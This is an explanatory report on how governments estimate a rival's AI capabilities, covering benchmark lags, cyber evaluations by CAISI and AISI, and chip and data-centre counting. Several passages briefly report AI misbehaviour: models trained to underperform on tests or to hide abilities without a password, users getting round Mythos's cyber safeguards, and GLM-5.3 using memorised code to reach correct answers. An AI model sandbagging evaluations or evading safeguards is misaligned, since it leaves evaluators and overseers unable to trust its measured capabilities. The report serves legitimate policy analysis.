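# Planning for a rival's unknown AI capabilities and defending AI infrastructure

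## Why a rival's AI capabilities are hard to verify

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge what the other side's systems can do, usually without any right to inspect them. They use that judgement to decide how much to spend on guarding data centres, which chips companies may sell abroad, and how quickly to repair the software that runs banks and power grids. Budgets and regulations follow their own schedules, so a legislature that funds next year's defences votes this year, whatever it has learned about the rival by then. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States planning about China, but the difficulty is general and China faces it too.

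American opinion on China's AI capabilities was badly split in mid-2026, judging by Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the U.S. lead at six to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the lead. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, thought China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier system. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's head of security, thought it "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". Testing published models could settle part of this disagreement, but it would not show how good China's unreleased models are.

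A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the US–China contest, Mythos could find software flaws that both human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the chips to run them can use the model, so a thief could run Mythos without Anthropic's permission. Some developers give their weights away. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that drew wide attention in June 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify it.

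Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Analysts often express it in multiples of Nvidia's H100 chip. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Capability lag is the number of months between one side's model reaching a level of performance and the other side's model matching it. If an American model passes a test in January and no Chinese model passes it until August, the lag on that test is seven months. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee, cited Epoch AI's figure for the average lag since 2023, which is also seven months. Lag can only be calculated from models that have been tested, so it excludes any model that outsiders haven't seen.

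Worst-case planning means preparing for the most damaging capability a rival could plausibly have, even if planners think a weaker one is more likely. For example, a government that believes its rival is seven months behind at finding software flaws might still repair its power-grid software as if the rival had caught up. Such planning depends heavily on which capabilities are plausible, and outsiders have little evidence for judging that.

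### Counting missiles and counting models

A rival's AI capabilities are harder to verify than its missiles. In its *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) estimated that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the American homeland and projected more than 16,000 by 2035. The projection may turn out wrong, but it is clear what would make it wrong. Missiles are built in factories and tested in the open air, and each can be in only one place at a time. Arms control has relied on these facts for decades. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons it gave off (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). No instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model. Even with a model's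 weights, researchers have no method for predicting its behavior from its internal structure that their own field would accept as conclusive.

Demonstrations are less useful for verifying AI capabilities than for verifying weapons. A nuclear test is hard to fake, but claims about AI are hard to substantiate, partly because AI is software and partly, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out, because the field has a history of misleading claims that hid how much of the work humans were doing.

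A rival may be able to run models it did not train, because model weights can be copied. Unlike a missile, a model stays with its original owner when another country obtains a copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open release, purchase and hacking as ways a Chinese project might obtain the weights of an American system. So even a perfect record of everything a rival had trained would not show everything it could run. Compute is the nearest thing to a stockpile, since it limits how many copies can run at once, and this is one reason outside analysts put so much effort into counting chips.

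The best model may also never be released. Developers test and use models internally first, and JPMorganChase notes that neither government, nor the companies under it, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, many American observers found the gap far narrower than they had supposed, since the work behind it had gone on out of their view. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by the national-security site The Cipher Brief, observes that China runs models it has not made public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. It could be larger because American companies also hold back models, and comparisons of released products miss what both sides have withheld. Neither Perez nor Stamos offers evidence that a superior Chinese model exists, but both argue that its absence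 from the public record proves little.

Data centres look more promising, because they are enormous and satellites can photograph them. But inferring a capability from a photograph takes several steps, and each adds uncertainty. Analysts count the cooling equipment on and around the building, estimate how much heat it can remove, infer how much electricity the site uses, and convert that into a number of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* works through this for Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. The cooling method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, which is a respectable result against a published expected capacity of 300. Still, the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, even though the site is in an open country where the local utility publishes its own figures. Ordinary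 satellite pictures show only the outside of buildings, not the chips, and they are better for tracking construction than for revealing what happens afterwards.

An analyst who knows exactly how much electricity a data center uses could still misjudge its compute by a factor of two by guessing wrongly about the chips inside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, which it believes runs Huawei's Ascend chips, gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or fewer than half as many per megawatt. The two estimates may not count power in quite the same way.

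Even an exact compute figure would not show how a rival is using its compute. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a place that may experiment on, train or deploy models, and a site that serves customers this month can be used to train a new model the next. A single model can also be trained at more than one site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres.

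Researchers are trying to infer a data centre's activity from its electricity use, but their results depend heavily on access. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second, in 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four different ways. For three of the four, a detector hardened against such disguises still caught at least 99 per cent of the training, without having seen that disguise before. These results require a probe at the chip, which no government will let a rival install without an agreement. The evidence is weaker for measurements taken further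 away. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole facility measured by a meter outside the chips, but tests its methods on simulated power traces for lack of real ones. Either approach, if it worked, would show that training was under way but not how good the resulting model was.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent ways states could check on each other's large-scale AI work, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and they think states could eventually have confidence in the result. But they expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research advances considerably, and they rank satellite pictures as a weaker supplement. Most of the scheme also assumes that states have reached an agreement.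 National intelligence work is the only one of the six for which they list possible unilateral use as an advantage, and they call its effectiveness unclear.

Even if a spy delivered the weights, a rival's capabilities would be hard to verify, because a model's performance also depends on the software tools, internet access, working time and compute for repeated attempts that its operator provides. If a model breaks into a test system once in ten attempts, an operator who can make only one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. With the same weights, an operator who can make twenty, and can tell when one has worked, has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, if the attempts are independent. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true gain is smaller. A missile's range, by contrast, does not vary in this way with its operator's budget. Testers can therefore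 establish a minimum level of capability, but, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes, the field has no general way to put an upper bound on what a model can do. Developers may also train a model to underperform in tests, or to withhold its full ability from anyone who lacks a password.

### Four things that "AI capability" can mean

Arguments about whether China is ahead in AI often go wrong because the parties are talking about different things. These include the quality of a country's best model, how widely its people and firms use AI, how far its armed forces have adopted it, and what its leaders intend. A country can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

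The United States shows that a country can lead in building AI models without leading in their use. Its companies build the strongest known models, but the Stanford AI Index, as reported by The Cipher Brief, ranks the country 24th in adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Singapore. China has made adoption its main focus. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet on the most advanced models and the Chinese strategy as a bet on spreading cheap, good-enough models through the whole economy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also finds that the two countries are pursuing different strategies. Ranking countries by their models doesn't show which strategy is working better.

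Military use is slower still. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models is "effectively meaningless" for war, because armed forces take years to turn a technology into an advantage. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon, for example, offers its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into a weapon or sensor that has to work when the connection fails. The argument is persuasive for drones and command systems but much weaker for cyber operations, where a model that finds software flaws needs no new vehicles or doctrine and very little troop training. A planner who assumed a delay of years for cyber operations would probably underestimate how soon a rival could use a new model.

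Intent is the hardest of the four to observe, and people often infer it from capability. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, medicine and public services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the board). If so, a hidden crash programme to build the most powerful possible model is less likely. But stated goals can change faster than a data centre can be built, and the same chips would serve either aim. The U.S. Intelligence Community assesses capability and intent separately when it writes about Taiwan. It judges that China's military is probably making steady but uneven progress on the forces it would need to seize the island, and that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027.

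### What the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment contains

The same document gives much less detail on AI. It calls AI a defining technology of the century and names China as "the most capable competitor", with the aim of displacing the United States as global leader by 2030. It says China is driving adoption at scale, at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. It also says Beijing is speeding up its efforts to rely less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, repeated the ranking and the 2030 aim in her 18 March statement to the Senate, which her office published (ODNI, 2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the document features AI prominently and does not mention disinformation.

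Of the four meanings, this covers adoption and intent. China's intent is public, since its 2017 plan, which JPMorganChase summarises, set 2030 as the date for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. On the best model, the agencies give a ranking but do not say how many months behind China is or what it may be holding back. The AI passage also does not say what China's armed forces have absorbed. Elsewhere in the document, the U.S. Intelligence Community estimates the membership of al-Qaeda, a clandestine group, at between 15,000 and 28,000, but it gives no range for Chinese AI. The agencies may well have one, because the published text is unclassified and its foreword offers policymakers more in a classified setting. Legislators, companies and allies who work from the public version have to make their own estimates.

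### The same problem in Beijing

Chinese planners face American laboratories that also keep their best work unreleased. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes these internal models as the real frontier of American AI. Beijing also has less access to its rival's models than Washington does. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American agency can download one and test it without a time limit, while the strongest American models are proprietary and a foreign government can at best query them.

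In 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company withdrew them from all users, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The department reportedly acted because officials learned that users could get round the safeguards that limited the models' cyber abilities. Washington was apparently still finding out what malicious users could do with the models, even though the developer was under its own jurisdiction. An analyst in Beijing would have had to rely on press coverage. Some in China were already calling Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek", JPMorganChase reports.

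That analyst is also unlikely to make charitable assumptions about what remains unknown. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes Beijing as deeply suspicious of American intentions, and thinks Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would make Washington more willing to start military action in a crisis. If Chinese planners see a defensive system that way, they have at least as much reason to assume the worst about an AI model they cannot examine that finds vulnerabilities in other people's software.

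## Testing the models a rival has released

The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly test Chinese open-weight models. Both tend to report the results as a lag in months, which ministers and senators can use. Converting test scores to months requires several choices, and in 2026 different choices led to estimates that leading Chinese models were between six weeks and eight months behind.

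### From test scores to months

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) based that figure on results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that a computer can score. It analysed the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. If many pupils each answer some of a large pool of questions, their right and wrong answers show both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as the pupils and the tasks as the questions.

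Each model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each task gets one number for its difficulty, δ. The chance p that a model solves a task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. Its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in ability. Evaluators can therefore place models given different tests on one scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

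CAISI scores ability in points, and every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it 12.5/13.5 of the time, or about 93 per cent. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 58 per cent of the time. The gap is much smaller on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95 per cent of the time, because GPT-5.5 solves it 99.6 per cent of the time.

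CAISI measures the lag in months by plotting models' ability against their release dates. It counts a model as part of a country's frontier if it beat every earlier model from that country, and it fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. Comparing individual models also gives a lag, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

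Statistical noise accounts for little of the uncertainty. CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month, so 28 points equals about half a month of progress.

A lag measured this way is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward measure, using an index of general ability that Epoch AI designed. On the forward measure, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would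 match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The forward measure is more useful for deciding how fast to repair software, because it estimates how long the rival will lack today's best American capability, but it is less reliable because it is a forecast.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own technical report implied a much shorter lag for V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, the model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reran one of these tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the result, so DeepSeek does not appear to have misreported its scores. The two estimates of the lag differ because CAISI and DeepSeek used different sets of tests.

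| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics competition) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
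| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

These are CAISI's measurements, with V4 Pro's last score estimated from part of the test. All three models score so high on mathematics and science that those tests would barely show even a large difference in ability. The last three tests are harder, and none of them appears in DeepSeek's report. Two of them use private tasks, so a developer can't easily train on the answers. But the hacking puzzles are public, and V4 Pro did worst on those, so memorised answers can't fully explain its uneven scores. DeepSeek may have put its effort into the kinds of task it reports.

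Something similar happened with GLM-5.2 in June. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Outsiders cannot check private tests. When CAISI published its V4 Pro results, it had not yet released a full description of PortBench. CAISI is also part of the department that runs American export controls, which gives a sceptic in Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the findings. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards, though the set could still have been unfavourable to V4 Pro from the start.

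At least one other private test also disagrees with CAISI's. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rediscover and exploit real vulnerabilities that the testers had found themselves, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6. Readers can inspect neither this test nor CAISI's, but the result is a reason not to treat CAISI's figures as an upper limit on Chinese ability.

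CAISI's results also depend on its decision to give five domains equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was V4 Pro's only abstract reasoning test, so for that model one set of puzzles counts as much as three mathematics competitions together. By July CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its overall measure and added a test of building software exploits. It then found GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may reflect the change of tests.

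Public rankings are even more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or "agentic" work (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools), and that none tested cyber skills, biology or serious mathematics. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic and short coding tasks, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. In the same week, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which estimates from the data how hard and how informative each benchmark is. I would trust Epoch's index more as a measure of general ability, although its score for Kimi K3 was preliminary and scaling01 computed it from only a handful of benchmarks.

 

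The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure compares scores on one public benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test have been rising. By late November the Artificial Analysis index showed a much larger gap, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its method.

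### What the cyber tests found

Governments have tested cyber skills more closely than any other dangerous ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The new figure is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

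The range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest suit a technically minded novice, and the eight hardest call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

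The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

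AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Their main measure was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running an attacker's code on the machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

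A model that scores zero out of 41 may still be able to succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would get that score about one time in twenty. UK AISI / CAISI also attach a wide margin of error to Kimi K3's overall cyber score, because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and its attempts are independent, an attacker who ran it a dozen times would be about as likely to succeed at least once as one who ran the best American model once. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed attempts have no consequences there, but on a well-guarded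 network the first failure might alert the defenders.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and three organisations tested it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI, in its assessment of 17 September, put the model about four months behind the American frontier on cyber benchmarks and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Anthropic ran 410 attempts on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of them and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview came out in April, so the lag on this test was also about four months.

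Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a free competitor. It also argues that governments should independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. But reporting that a free model nearly equals one of its own products is unlikely to help Anthropic's sales, and Kumari notes that Anthropic found its results broadly in line with CAISI's. The numbers are probably sound, and Anthropic's interest is more of a concern in its choice of which tests to run and publicise.

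The security company Irregular found a larger gap. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that require carrying an attack through several dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios differed, so the fractions are only roughly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

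Z.ai's own figures also suggest that the lag varies between cyber tasks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4 against 78.0). Together with the other results, these scores suggest that Chinese models are nearly level with US models at finding flaws, some months behind at turning them into working exploits, and furthest behind at running long attacks.

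### Errors in both directions

A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. An error that affects both countries' models equally leaves the measured lag roughly unchanged, so the main concern is errors that affect one side more.

Memorised answers make a model look more capable. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change by comparison, without understanding why it is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights. In some runs memory only confirmed what the model had already found, and Irregular had seen the same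 behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear how much this distorts estimates of the lag. Anthropic's researchers partly addressed this question by having GLM-5.3 look for unknown vulnerabilities in a browser, which it could not have memorised. The model found several and combined them into a working exploit.

Weak tools make a model look worse. CAISI runs every model in the same simple program, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. This keeps the comparison even, but a developer or an intelligence service would build a program better suited to its own model. Small details can also matter a good deal. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its mathematics answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, enough to turn GLM-5.2's narrow lead over Opus 4.8 on one competition into a clear deficit. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2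 scored about 21 per cent in CAISI's test in early July and 24 per cent in the joint exercise with AISI later that month.

AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. American models had an advantage because the two institutes tested them with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, so refusals did little to lower their scores.

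Small computing budgets also make a model look worse, especially one that reasons at length before acting. CAISI allowed about a million tokens for each hacking puzzle, counting text the model reads at a reduced rate. To check whether its own limit mattered, AISI raised it to 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 tasks. Each Chinese model still matched the same American models, so the budget does not seem to have changed the lag on short tasks.

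The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models, however. At advertised prices, a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra runs wouldn't help if the model always stalled at the same step. But if success depends partly on chance, a test that gives every model the same number of attempts understates what the cheaper model can do for the same money.

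Deliberate underperformance is the hardest error to rule out. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. This check would reveal a fault that lowered every score, but it would miss a model trained to hide only its cyber skills. Companies usually want their released models to score well, and Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* advertises its cyber ability. A government that wanted to hide a capability could more easily keep the whole model secret. Deliberate underperformance is therefore a smaller worry for published commercial models than weak tools or small budgets, although the tests so far could easily have missed it.

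### Why each domain needs its own lag

The published estimates from April 2026 onwards differ more by what the testers measured than by which Chinese model they tested.

| Chinese model | What was measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Five domains combined | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Four domains combined | 6 | CAISI |
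| GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 | CAISI, in Kumari |
| GLM-5.3 | General ability, against Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware |

Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. No test has yet measured a lag that long for GLM-5.3 or its successors.

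CAISI's overall score is calculated as if one model's advantage over another were the same on every task. A gap of 460 points implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4 Pro's, in both mathematics and hacking. But the two tied on one mathematics competition, while GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hacking puzzles. The overall lag of eight months is an average, and the real lag may be close to zero in some domains and much longer than eight months in others.

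A rival's strong and weak domains also change. When CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 per cent to 91.8, but trailed it badly on a set of hacking challenges, 40.0 to 73.5. Cyber was then the obvious Chinese weakness. By June 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.2's lag in cyber at two months less than its overall lag. A planner who had relied on the 2025 results would have expected more time to prepare for Chinese cyber tools than there was.

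Ability in a single domain can also improve very quickly. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled in about two months, and the company says cyber ability grew faster than it expected. In July, scaling01's central projections were that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general ability between late December 2026 and March 2027. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August. The projection may still prove right about general ability, but anyone who had used it to schedule software repairs would have scheduled them at least four months too late.

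Policymakers nonetheless tend to argue about a single figure for the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that anxiety about China influences the debate more than the figures do. Her criticism is fair for general ability. But a five-month slowdown would fit within a six-month overall lead and exceed a four-month lead in cyber, so anyone who accepted Amodei's rule would still have to say which lead it refers to.

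Some dangers have no published lag. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A health ministry preparing for biological misuse therefore cannot assume the four-month cyber lag applies, and CAISI's test does not measure a lag for biology.

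## Estimating what a rival has not released

Outsiders cannot test a model that a rival keeps secret, but training it required chips, data centers, electricity and staff. Analysts can use estimates of those inputs to set an upper limit on the project's training compute. Compute is easier to estimate than the model's capabilities, but only loosely tied to them.

### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips that Chinese organisations obtain through four routes. Zakaria converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's.

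| Route | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The error depends mostly on what records are available. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, so the range for legal purchases is narrow. Smugglers do not, so a single court case can change the estimate. Zakaria's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggled chips, nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

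ChinaTalk's range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right if every estimate erred in the same direction, but if the errors are independent, some cancel and the 90 per cent range should be narrower. A secret project would also probably avoid the rented chips, which are in other countries and belong to other people, so the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China are a better starting point for estimating its computing power.

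Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, instead estimates the total from how much work China's chips do. He reckons that chatbots, business software, surveillance and the like keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips in service are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so he divides by 0.55 and gets 431,000. He adds 128,000 for training, then divides by 20 per cent, his guess at the share of all China's chips that are doing anything at a given moment. The result is 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's, though neither had seen the other's figure.

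The agreement is weaker support than it looks. Corvino's own range for that last share, 10 to 30 per cent, gives 1.9 to 5.6 million. He also seems to allow for idle chips twice, once at 55 per cent and again at 20 per cent. Dividing only the chips at work, including a yearly average of about 34,000 for training, by 20 per cent gives roughly 1.4 million.

Chip counts can mislead in other ways. A government can hide chips by buying them through front companies, but it can also appear to have more than it does. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes "fake" and "pseudo" clusters of 10,000 chips. Chinese-made chips may also run slower than advertised, and developers find the chips' software unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Any count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the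 computing power of chips newly sold worldwide is doubling every nine months.

### Buildings, people, money and orders

Satellite images can help date a data centre's opening as well as suggest its size. Epoch AI concluded that one building at Huawei's Horinger site was running in June 2025, partly because images showed coloured smears around its cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. For another building, it relied on a local government's notice of a completion filing. Horinger's buildings took about two years on average to go from a bare shell to full operation, so outsiders can spot a new site well before it is fully running.

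A government could avoid giving that warning by putting the chips in existing data centres, or by building where one more data centre would attract no attention. Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has 89 data centres running or planned, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). The factor-of-two error in converting power to chips applies only to buildings that an analyst has found, and does not account for chips in buildings the analyst has missed.

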